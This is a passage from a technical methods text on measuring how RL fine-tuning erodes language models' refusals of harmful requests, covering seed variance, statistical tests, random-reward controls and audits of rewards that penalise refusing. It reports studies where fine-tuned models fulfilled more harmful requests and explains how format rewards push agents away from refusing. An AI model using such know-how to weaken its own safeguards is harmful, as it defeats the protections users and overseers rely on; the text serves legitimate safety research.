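Templates and software shift a given model's result in one direction, so using more prompts doesn't average the effect out, and the shift may differ between models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same mathematics models on five computing clusters, and one model's accuracy varied by up to 8 points on a 30-question test. When they switched between two evaluation programs, one model scored 26.6% with both, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with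 the other. Instruction-tuned models also did worse without their chat templates.

All arms should therefore use the same template, software and type of processor. The experimenter can then repeat the whole evaluation with the old template.

### The training seed

An error bar over prompts shows how precisely the experimenter has measured one trained model's refusal rate, not how much that rate varies between training seeds. A million prompts would make the error bar almost disappear, but a model trained with another seed could still refuse five points less often. Repeated evaluations of one checkpoint don't measure this variation either. Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 evaluations of each model, mostly on tests with 30 or 40 questions, but they didn't retrain the models.

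In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw almost no gain in accuracy, and built five more training datasets to fix the problem. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any of the differences they had been interpreting.

Refusals can vary about as much between seeds. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. For five normally distributed results, a 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, which includes some noise from sampling the answers.

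Both studies used SFT. RL runs seem to vary less, at least in their task scores. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), RL on programming tasks gave standard deviations across three seeds of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.5 or less for a 32-billion-parameter one. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) had average mathematics scores between 49.5% and 50.2%. In *WinDOM* (2026), where models learned to locate items on a screen, three seeds were within 0.9 points of one another on every test. The seed in that study controlled which 8,000 prompts entered training, their order, and the random sampling of attempts. All three runs started from the same checkpoint, so the spread doesn't include variation from the model's earlier training.

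Task accuracy may be a poor guide to how much refusals vary between seeds, because every run is trained to improve accuracy. In *QLPO* (2026), the standard deviation of accuracy across GRPO seeds was 0.5 to 0.7 points, but response length varied by about 12% of its average. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), single-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics ranged from 7.6% to 8.7% across three GRPO seeds, while the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts ranged from 43.3% to 47.8%. If the reward ignores refusal, refusal could plausibly vary more than the task score does. A standard deviation of 3 points in the refusal rate is a reasonable guess for planning, but an experimenter should replace it with a figure from pilot runs.

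Three pilot runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between seeds. In *PRIOR* (2026), the standard deviation of accuracy after GRPO was 0.19 points from one starting model and 1.08 from another, with three seeds each. With only three normally distributed results, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. The true standard deviations for the two starting models could therefore be the same.

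### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Both models in the opening example answered the same 300 prompts, so the experimenter can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose the results were as follows.

| | Conflict model refuses | Conflict model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No-conflict model refuses** | 249 | 21 |
| **No-conflict model complies** | 6 | 24 |

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. If neither model refused more often in general, the 27 disagreements should split about evenly, but they split 21 to 6. The test statistic is (21 − 6)²/(21 + 6) = 8.3, and an exact binomial test gives p = 0.006. A test that ignored the pairing would give p = 0.06.

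Newcombe's interval gives a range for the difference and works better than the usual formula when rates are close to 0% or 100%. It starts from a Wilson interval for each rate, which is 86.1% to 92.9% for the first model and 80.5% to 88.6% for the second. It then combines the distances from each rate to its limits, allowing for the correlation φ between the two models' results:

lower limit = d − √(A² − 2φAB + B²)

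Here d is the difference of 5 points, A is the distance from the higher rate down to its lower limit (3.9 points), and B is the distance from the lower rate up to its upper limit (3.6 points). The correlation φ is 0.61. The upper limit uses the other two distances in the same way. The interval runs from about 1.7 to 8.6 points.

Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. If the models disagree on 9% of prompts, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power (an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real) takes about 275 prompts with pairing and about 680 per model without it. McNemar's test requires one answer per prompt from each model. If there are several, the experimenter can calculate the difference in refusal rate for each prompt and use the standard error of those differences, as Miller recommends.

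A p-value of 0.006 is strong evidence that these two models differ, but only weak evidence that the conflict caused the difference. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, two runs with identical settings will differ by 5 points or more about a quarter of the time. Those differences would often be significant under McNemar's test too.

### How many seeds an experiment needs

When every model answers the same n prompts and each arm has S seeds, the variance of the difference between the arms' average refusal rates is approximately

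Var(D) = 2s²/S + ω²/n

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured refusal rates across the seeds of one arm, so it already includes the noise from sampling answers. ω² measures how much the true difference between the arms varies from prompt to prompt. If the conclusion is only about those n prompts, the second term is unnecessary.

Suppose s is 3 points and ω² is 0.03. With one seed per arm and 300 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points. Using 1,200 prompts lowers it only to 4.3 points, while using six seeds per arm with 300 prompts lowers it to 2.0.

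For a fixed set of prompts, the number of seeds per arm needed to detect a difference Δ at the 5% level with 80% power is about

S = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s²/Δ²

With s = 3 and Δ = 5, this gives 5.6, which rounds up to 6 seeds per arm. The formula treats s as known, but the experimenter has to estimate it from the same few runs and should therefore use a t-test, which raises the requirement to 7. This table gives the numbers for a t-test.

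| Standard deviation between seeds | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 6 seeds per arm | 3 | 2 |
| 3 points | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| 4.5 points | 37 | 14 | 5 |

A typical agent-training run takes 48 GPU-hours, as noted earlier, so 7 seeds in each of two arms would take 672 GPU-hours. With three seeds per arm, which is common in the RL studies above, an experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did a similar calculation and found that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect and 40 to detect a smaller one, both more than they could run.

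The t-test should use one refusal rate per training run. Pooling the answers from all seven runs would count 2,100 answers per arm as independent observations, but only seven models were trained independently, so the p-value would be far too small.

Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce the noise in the difference between them if it makes their results rise and fall together. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO and a variant shared three seeds, and the variant beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the smaller model. The standard deviation of these differences is about 0.2, whereas independent runs with the same variability would give about 0.8. But pairing didn't reduce the noise in single-attempt accuracy in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, where the differences were −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points. Even repeating a run with the same seed won't necessarily reproduce it. In *LODESTAR*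 (2026), a rerun moved the score by 0.1 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds. It makes sense to share seeds between arms but plan the number of runs as though this won't help.

### What else to measure besides refusal

If a starting model refuses 99% of blatant requests, its refusal rate has little room to rise, and even a considerable weakening may be hard to detect. If RL halves the odds of refusing, a 99% refusal rate falls only to 98%, while a 50% rate falls to 33%. Similar problems arise near 0%. A good test therefore includes both borderline and blatant requests and reports them separately. Miller suggests using token probabilities, which removes sampling noise. The probability that a reply opens with a refusal could fall before any answer changes, although Tian and colleagues found that models sometimes open with a refusal and then comply.

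The DrugAgent results showed that refusals can fall without a rise in harmful answers, because the new answers may be harmless or incoherent. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of replies to requests for hate speech on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge counted two models' replies to the same request as compliance, but one scored 0.90 and the other, a rambling sentence about the economy, scored 0.04. At a minimum, a judge should have separate labels for refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and incoherent text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring perplexity as a warning sign of incoherence. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability.

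Harmless prompts that look dangerous help show whether a model has become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or just less inclined to refuse. Suppose a model initially refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 20% of these lookalikes. If the rates after RL are 85% and 10%, the model has become more willing to answer in general, and it separates the two kinds slightly better than before. If they are 85% and 20%, it separates them less well. A test that used only harmful prompts would give the same result in both cases.

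Four widely used benchmarks cover different parts of the problem.

| Benchmark | Contents | Main use here | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful chat requests, including some for copyrighted text | Refusal rate in chat | Copyright requests can dominate a change |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful chat requests, with a score for how specific and convincing an answer is | Separating useful harmful answers from empty ones | The score can fall because the model became less capable |
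| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts | Over-refusal | Too small to detect changes of a few points |
| AgentHarm | 110 harmful multi-step tasks with tools, expanded to 440 by variations | Refusal and harmful actions by agents | Variations of one task are not independent |

At a refusal rate of 90%, 440 independent tasks would give a standard error of 1.4 points. If the four versions of each AgentHarm task always produced the same result, there would be only 110 independent results, and the standard error would be 2.9 points. Agent benchmarks make it easier to mistake incompetence for safety, since an agent that keeps calling the wrong tool will complete few harmful tasks. Running harmless versions of the same tasks shows whether the agent can do the work. A model trained with RL to use tools needs to be tested on both a chat benchmark and an agent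 benchmark.

### Many comparisons and claims of no change

Each extra benchmark, judge or checkpoint makes it more likely that at least one comparison will be significant by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for comparing evaluations, reanalyzed a public set of model scores and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

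The simplest protection against false positives from multiple tests is to choose one main benchmark, judge and comparison before training. For the others, Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant, because 0.02 is above 0.0167.

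A large p-value is not enough to support a claim that RL left refusals unchanged, like Cho and colleagues' claim that safety did not fall, because a small or noisy experiment will usually fail to find a difference. In an equivalence test, the experimenter first chooses the largest change they would consider unimportant, say 3 points. The result supports the claim at the 5% level only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. A measured fall of 1 point with a standard error of 1.7 has a 90% interval from −3.8 to +1.8, which is inconclusive because it includes 0 but extends below −3.

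Showing equivalence can take many runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points and the equivalence limit is also 3 points, two trained arms need about 18 seeds each for an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero. With a limit of 5 points, they need about 7 each. Comparing trained models with a single fixed starting model takes about half as many seeds as each arm needs in a comparison of two trained arms, because the starting model adds no variation between seeds. A one-sided test is enough to rule out only a fall in refusals, and for the 3-point limit it takes about 13 seeds per arm.

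## Control runs with random, constant and format-only rewards

A control run repeats the original training with the same prompts, starting model and settings, but with a reward that contains less information. *VeriLogic* used random rewards as a control, and they reproduced most of the apparent gain from GRPO. For studying refusals, the most useful replacements are a constant reward, a random reward, and a reward that checks only the format of the response.

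### What each control keeps and removes

A constant reward gives every attempt in a GRPO group an advantage of zero, so the reward contributes no gradient. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this in mathematics training and found no change in accuracy, as expected.

If refusals change anyway, the cause must be somewhere else in the pipeline. The evaluation may use a different chat template, or the program may have saved the weights at lower numerical precision. An auxiliary loss, such as a bonus for varied output, could still be active. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, is a less likely cause. At Shao and colleagues' learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a typical decay setting of 0.01, 300 steps would shrink the weights by about 1.5 parts per million.

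The zero-advantage argument depends on subtracting the group's mean. PPO usually estimates the expected reward with a second network, so a constant reward can produce non-zero advantages until that network has learned the constant. Some GRPO variants discard any group whose responses all score the same and sample again, so a constant reward would leave them with no training data.

A random reward gives each attempt 1 with probability γ and 0 otherwise, so it carries no information about which attempts are better, but the weights still change. A random reward with γ = 0.5 is often a poor match for the real one, because the size of an advantage depends on how many attempts in the group succeed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that in a group of 16, a single successful attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1.

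A better-matched control shuffles the real rewards within each group. In the port scanner example, the rewards were 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with the 1 going to the only compliant answer. After shuffling, the 1 goes to a refusal four times out of five. The group keeps the same spread of advantages, but the compliant answer's average advantage is now (1/5)(2) + (4/5)(−0.5) = 0, so the rewards no longer favour compliance on average.

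A format-only reward depends on whether the reply has the required tags or answer box, regardless of whether the answer is right. It removes the pressure to be correct but keeps the pressure to follow the response template. If a plain refusal lacks the tags, this control still penalizes refusals, so it can't separate the effect of the reply's format from the effect of direct reward pressure against refusing.

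### Why a random reward still changes the model

Without clipping, a random reward has an expected gradient of zero, because the advantage averages zero and is independent of the response. Clipping breaks this balance. The gradient for a token is A·∇ρ, except that it becomes zero when A is positive and ρ is above 1 + ε, or when A is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε. If μ is the average contribution of the positive advantages, the negative ones contribute −μ, and the expected gradient is

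- μ∇ρ when ρ < 1 − ε
- 0 when ρ is between the two limits
- −μ∇ρ when ρ > 1 + ε

Clipping therefore pushes a token's probability back towards its value under the old policy. This can't happen in the first update of a round, when ρ is 1 for every token, but Shao and colleagues made eight updates per round.

Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. In Shao and colleagues' example, ε is 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so clipping can take effect after a small increase.

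The same calculation applies to refusals. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 85% of the time and a compliant phrase 15% of the time, and a single number, the log-odds of complying, determines which it uses. Earlier updates in the round have moved compliance to either 20% or 10%, with equal probability, and random rewards give advantages of +1 or −1. The derivative of the compliance probability p with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p).

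| Compliance after earlier updates | Its ratio ρ | Gradient removed by clipping | Expected gradient on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.33 | When compliance is rewarded | −0.5 × 0.16 = −0.080 |
| 10% | 0.67 | When compliance is penalized | +0.5 × 0.09 = +0.045 |

The ratio for refusals stays between 0.94 and 1.06, so clipping doesn't affect them directly. The average gradient on compliance is −0.0175, so a coin-toss reward makes refusals more likely. If the model had complied 85% of the time, the same bias would have made refusals less likely.

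Noise also affects the result, because each actual update differs from the expected one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified update without clipping for a model that chooses between two responses. On average, random rewards make the choice less predictable if one response already has a probability above about 82%. In that simplified setting, noise would tend to weaken a habit of refusing 95% of the time, while clipping would tend to strengthen it. The algebra alone doesn't show which effect is larger in a real run.

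### Mathematics gains from meaningless rewards

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on the same problems under each of five rewards. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 16 attempts per problem and no KL penalty. Before training, the model correctly answered 49.4% of the 500 test problems in MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
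|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common answer among 64 samples from the starting model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward worked even with γ = 0.001, when on average only about one of the 64 problems in each step had a rewarded attempt. But results differed sharply between model families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo2 models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models gained little from the meaningless rewards or got worse.

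Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65.0% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98.0% of its answers but was more accurate without it, so strengthening that tendency would not have helped.

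Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though a few seeds still improved a lot. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, while the February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues gives clipping bias as the explanation. The ICML version, *Spurious Rewards*, also recommends spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls.

### What the replies settled

One objection is that the untrained model's score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat what standard prompting achieves without training. Shao and colleagues report supporting evidence in their appendix, where adding a paragraph of Latin placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards did.

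In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500 during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The model never did so on a benchmark released after its own release. When the researchers trained it on newly generated arithmetic, correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the memorization account by tracing the effect to particular layers.

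Chen, Li and colleagues disputed both the clipping and the memorization explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, but this is weaker evidence than the runs that improved without clipping. The unclipped part is noise that mostly cancels over hundreds of updates, while a small bias from clipping can accumulate. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning also gained from random rewards, but the researchers acknowledged signs of contamination in its base model, so this is weak evidence against memorization.

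*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that random rewards can raise accuracy without memorization. Using synthetic arithmetic problems, the researchers trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical saved responses with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs, training on responses from the later checkpoint raised the earlier one's accuracy by an average of 2.9 points and the later one's by 13.7. Because the responses and rewards were the same for both, the difference must come from the starting model.

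The prompt also affected the results. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

As of late 2026, the evidence shows that random rewards can improve a model that has not memorized the test problems, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the starting model. Researchers still disagree about the role of clipping. In an experiment on refusals, the control should start from the exact checkpoint being studied and use the same system prompt and template. Results from another model, or even from another checkpoint in the same series, are a poor substitute for running this control.

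A random-reward run could leave refusals unchanged because the model barely responds to this kind of training. Random rewards have had large effects mostly on models without extensive post-training, but models that refuse reliably have usually had it. Shao and colleagues found that two Qwen models that had already had RL improved very little with any reward, even one for correct answers.

### Evidence on refusals

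A single, non-exhaustive search of arXiv found no studies that ran these controls and measured refusal. The closest studies reward safety itself. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes training agents using GRPO with a reward that covers safe tool use and refusal. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a safety judge's probability as the reward, and training lowered the success rate of HarmBench attacks on a Qwen model to about a fifth of its starting value. These results show that an informative safety reward can change behaviour, but not how much refusals would change with an uninformative one.

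### From results to explanations

This table applies when all arms start from the same model and use the same prompts. "Stable" means the arm passed an equivalence test.

| Constant | Random | Format-only | Full reward | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Any result | Any result | Any result | Flawed evaluation or a pipeline fault, which needs fixing before the other arms mean much |
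| Stable | Falls | Falls | Falls about as much | Incidental drift, interference or off-policy data, with no need for an informative reward |
| Stable | Stable | Falls | Falls about as much | Changed form of reply, direct reward pressure from the format rule, or drift from learning the format |
| Stable | Stable | Stable | Falls | Direct reward pressure from the correctness rule, or drift or interference from learning the task |
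| Stable | Rises | Stable or rises | Stable | A loss due to the full reward, hidden by updates that would otherwise strengthen refusal |
| Stable | Stable | Stable | Stable | No loss to explain, or a test that is too easy to pass |

In every row where training lowers refusals, they may also have fallen because none of these arms contains refusal examples to maintain them. Intermediate results are likely too. If refusals fall half as much in the format-only arm as in the full-reward arm, the other half of the drop may come from correctness or from an interaction between correctness and format.

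### A worked case with a search agent

Suppose a search agent is rewarded much like the agents in Yang and colleagues' study. It earns 1 for an answer in valid tags that exactly matches the reference, 0.2 for a wrong answer in valid tags, and 0 for anything else. Some training questions are about drugs or weapons, and the starting model sometimes refuses them in plain text.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even a small format term can strongly penalize refusal. If one attempt refuses and four give wrong answers in valid tags, the rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The refusal gets an advantage of −2, the same as if each tagged answer had received a reward of 1. If one of the tagged answers is correct, the refusal's advantage is only about −0.9. The format term therefore penalizes refusal most strongly on questions that the model can't answer.

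The experimenter trains seven seeds each with the full reward, shuffled rewards and the format-only reward, plus one constant-reward run. These results are invented.

| Model | Refusal rate on harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 92% |
| Constant reward | 92% |
| Shuffled rewards | 90% |
| Format-only reward | 83% |
| Full reward | 81% |

The constant arm shows no sign of a pipeline fault. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, the 7-point gap between the shuffled and format-only arms has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 10.5 points, so the format reward very probably lowers refusals. The 2-point gap between the format-only and full-reward arms has an interval of −1.5 to 5.5 points, so the effect of correctness is uncertain.

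The experimenter can next test the format-only models with the old chat template. If they refuse about 90% of the time, the form of the reply is the best explanation. If they still refuse about 83% of the time, another format-only arm could give refusals the same 0.2 reward as tagged answers. If the refusal rate recovers in that arm, that would suggest the penalty on refusing caused the drop, provided that the models still learned the tags and drifted about as far as those in the first arm.

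### How these controls can mislead

A control may learn almost nothing and therefore drift much less than the full-reward arm. For example, a format-only run stops receiving a reward gradient once every attempt has valid tags, perhaps after 30 steps. Its refusals may survive because training effectively ended, and it would be a mistake to conclude that rewarding format is harmless. Comparing the arms at equal drift helps avoid this mistake. Training the control for longer won't help if all its advantages are zero.

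Response length can also differ between arms. A model that learns to search several times before answering produces longer responses than one trained with random rewards, and a judge may score the longer responses differently or a token limit may cut them off. Length can also be part of what the reward teaches. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), rewarding only format and length improved mathematics scores, even without clipping and on uncontaminated tests. If the full-reward arm's responses become much longer, a control that rewards format and a similar length would show whether rewarding correctness has any further effect.

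Random-reward arms can need more seeds than other arms. In Mao and colleagues' most responsive checkpoint, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, but four of the eight runs accounted for most of that gain. If half of all runs show a large effect, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of the runs in a three-seed experiment will show it, and the same chance that all three will. The experimenter should plot each seed separately, because the average may not resemble any of them. Running more seeds takes a lot of compute. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 192 GPU-hours, so the 15 control runs in the search-agent example would take about 2,880 GPU-hours at that rate.

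Choosing which checkpoint to report by its results can bias a control run with random rewards. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards provide no information about correctness, but only if no training decision depends on the correct answers. Keeping the checkpoint with the best task score breaks that condition, and keeping the one with the lowest refusal rate would exaggerate the loss of refusals. The experimenter should fix the number of steps in advance and report the final checkpoint of every run.

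## Testing whether the task reward itself punishes refusal

In the search-agent example, a plain refusal earned less reward than a wrong answer in valid tags. This is a task-refusal conflict, which means that refusing earns less reward than complying during training. Experimenters should look for such conflicts before training new arms.

### Auditing an existing environment

The audit has five steps.

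1. Label every training prompt as harmful, borderline or harmless.
2. Sample about 16 attempts per prompt from the starting model. Score them with the exact reward function from the original run, including any format rules, length terms and time limits.
3. Label each attempt as a refusal or not, and separately record whether its content is harmful.
4. On each prompt that produced both refusals and other replies, subtract the average reward of the refusals from the average reward of the others. This is the prompt's reward gap.
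5. On the remaining prompts, score a fixed written refusal. This shows what refusing would earn, though not what complying would.

Harmless prompts belong in the audit because pressure against over-refusal could spread to harmful prompts.

For step 3, *Jev-as-a-Reward* provides separate questions about harmful content and refusal. Under its refusal question, replies that deflect, lecture or answer only a sanitized version of the request also count as refusals. Some of those replies could earn full reward, which would make the gap look smaller, so it is worth calculating the gap for plain refusals separately.

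An agent can refuse at any point in a task, and one that follows a malicious instruction for several steps before stopping may get the same outcome reward as one that refused immediately. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* gives the agent a tool for refusing, which ends the attempt and records a reason. With such a tool, experimenters can see in the log when the agent used it to refuse, but they still need a judge to find refusals written as ordinary text.

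The reward gap between complying and refusing needs to be calculated within each prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are algebra problems, which the model never refuses and solves 80% of the time. The other half are security tasks, which it refuses half the time and solves in 10% of its other attempts. Over all attempts, complying earns an average of 0.57 and refusing earns 0. Most of that gap exists because the algebra problems are easier, and on the security tasks alone it is 0.10.

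As with the format reward in the search-agent example, GRPO's rescaling can turn a small reward gap into strong pressure. Suppose a group of eight attempts at a security task contains four refusals, three broken programs and one working program. Complying then earns 0.25 more reward on average than refusing. After rescaling, the working program has an advantage of +2.65 and every other attempt has −0.38, so complying has an average advantage 0.76 higher than refusing. The audit should report how many prompts the model sometimes refuses and sometimes solves, and the average advantage of refusals on those prompts.

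### What a reward gap does at the optimum

Cho and colleagues prove an exact equality in their appendix and derive from it their bound on the change in safety. The equality also gives the change in refusals on a single prompt. Let s be 1 if a response is a refusal and 0 otherwise, let g be the response's reward, and let w = exp(g/β). All averages below are over the starting model's responses to that prompt, so E[s] is the starting model's refusal rate on it.

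At the optimum given earlier, each response has its starting probability multiplied by w and divided by E[w]. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves independently that this optimum is unique (its β is the inverse of the one used here). The refusal rate at the optimum is therefore

E*[s] = E[s·w] / E[w]

By the definition of covariance, E[s·w] = E[s]·E[w] + Cov(s, w). Substituting this and subtracting the starting rate gives

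E*[s] − E[s] = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Suppose the starting model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, complying earns a reward of 1, refusing earns 0, and β is 0.5. Then a refusal has w = 1 and a compliant answer has w = e² ≈ 7.39.

- E[w] = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.39 = 1.639
- E[s·w] = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- Cov(s, w) = 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.639 = −0.575
- Change in refusal = −0.575 / 1.639 = −0.351

The refusal rate falls from 90% to about 55%. At β = 0.1, a compliant answer has w = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, and the rate falls to 0.04%. If both kinds of response earn the same reward, w is constant, the covariance is zero, and the rate stays at 90% for every β. This table gives the refusal rate at the optimum for other reward gaps.

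| Reward for complying minus reward for refusing | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 55% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| −0.2 | 93% | 99% |

In this example, only the gap divided by β matters. A gap of 0.2, which could come from a minor formatting rule, reduces refusal as much at β = 0.1 as a gap of 1 does at β = 0.5. Under the formula, changing β has no direct effect on a prompt with no gap, so a KL sweep is hard to interpret without an audit.

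Real runs often use a much smaller β. Cho and colleagues list 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter one. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 would lower the refusal rate in the example to 0.04% at the optimum. Predictions based on a few samples are also very unstable. With β = 0.05 and 16 attempts, the predicted refusal rate is almost zero if one attempt is a rewarded compliant answer and the other 15 are refusals, but it doesn't change if all 16 are refusals.

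How far a run gets towards the optimum depends partly on the starting refusal rate. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) analyses a model that chooses between answering and abstaining. If p is the probability of answering, the gradients of the expected reward and the KL penalty with respect to the log-odds of answering both contain the factor p(1 − p). The same mathematics applies to complying and refusing. The factor is 0.09 for a borderline prompt that the model complies with 10% of the time, and about 0.001 for a blatant request that it complies with 0.1% of the time. Without GRPO's rescaling, the same reward gap would initially move the log-odds about 90 times as fast on the borderline prompt. A run could therefore lose many borderline refusals while its refusals of blatant requests barely change.

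### Harmful prompts that are absent from training

The equality applies only to prompts in the training set. On harmful prompts outside it, refusals can change only through the shared weights, for example by incidental drift.

The independence condition that Cho and colleagues rely on holds trivially for an ordinary algebra problem, because practically every response to one is safe. But nothing follows from this about a harmful prompt in a safety test, so the theorem alone can't explain their results after training on mathematics and code.

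Changes can also spread between prompts within the training set. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes GRPO training on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, training rewarded the model for recovering from unsafe reasoning and giving a safe final answer. The answers soon stopped getting safer, but the reward for the reasoning continued to drive training, and over-refusal on harmless prompts got worse. The paper attributes this to a KL budget shared by both kinds of prompt. In the formula, each prompt has its own optimum, so this effect presumably also depends on shared weights.

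An audit that finds no reward gap on any prompt makes direct reward pressure an unlikely explanation. If it finds gaps, the pressure exists, but the experimenter has to train new experimental arms to measure how much of the drop in a refusal benchmark score the pressure caused.

### Removing the conflict or paying for refusals

The most obvious arm leaves out every prompt with a positive reward gap. It should replace them with the same number of prompts of similar difficulty, or the model will get less training. A second arm can remove only the harmful prompts and keep the harmless ones that the model sometimes refuses. If refusals of harmful requests still fall in the second arm but not in the first, training the model to stop refusing harmless requests is probably part of the cause.

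However, removing prompts also changes the topics in the training set. A model trained without security tasks may still refuse malware requests simply because it trained on nothing similar. A run that keeps every prompt but changes the reward for refusing avoids this problem.

One way to make the reward neutral is to give each refusal the average reward of the attempts in its group that weren't refusals. In the security example, the four programs got 0, 0, 0 and 1, so each refusal would get 0.25. The group average is then 0.25 as well, so the refusals have an advantage of zero. The working program still has a positive advantage and the broken ones a negative one, so the model can keep learning the task. A fixed reward for refusing can't stay neutral, because the neutral value depends on how often the model succeeds.

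Rewarding refusals more than compliance adds a new push towards refusal, which could offset a loss of refusals from any cause, just as refusal examples in the training mix could. Recovery under a neutral reward is therefore much better evidence that the original reward was responsible.

### Evidence from questions that models can't answer

The reward can also strongly affect a different kind of refusal, declining to answer unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics using PPO, with a prompt telling them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. In the standard runs, every problem was supposed to have an answer, so "I don't know" earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. All four models became less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate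 on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the same word problems. Its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic was 85% instead of 90%. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after standard RL. But all five tests with answerable questions were about mathematics, so the model may have learned to decline factual questions in general.

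These results fit direct reward pressure but don't isolate it, because the new problems both rewarded refusal and gave the model examples of when to refuse. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner comparison in *KARL*. They used GRPO to train two models on general-knowledge questions with two rewards that differed only in the score for a wrong answer. "I don't know" earned 0 under both.

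| Training | Llama-3.1-8B abstains | Llama-3.1-8B correct | Qwen2.5-7B abstains | Qwen2.5-7B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 38.7% | 32.5% | 23.0% |
| Wrong answers earn 0 | 0.0% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| Wrong answers earn −1 | 53.6% | 34.9% | 83.0% | 11.9% |

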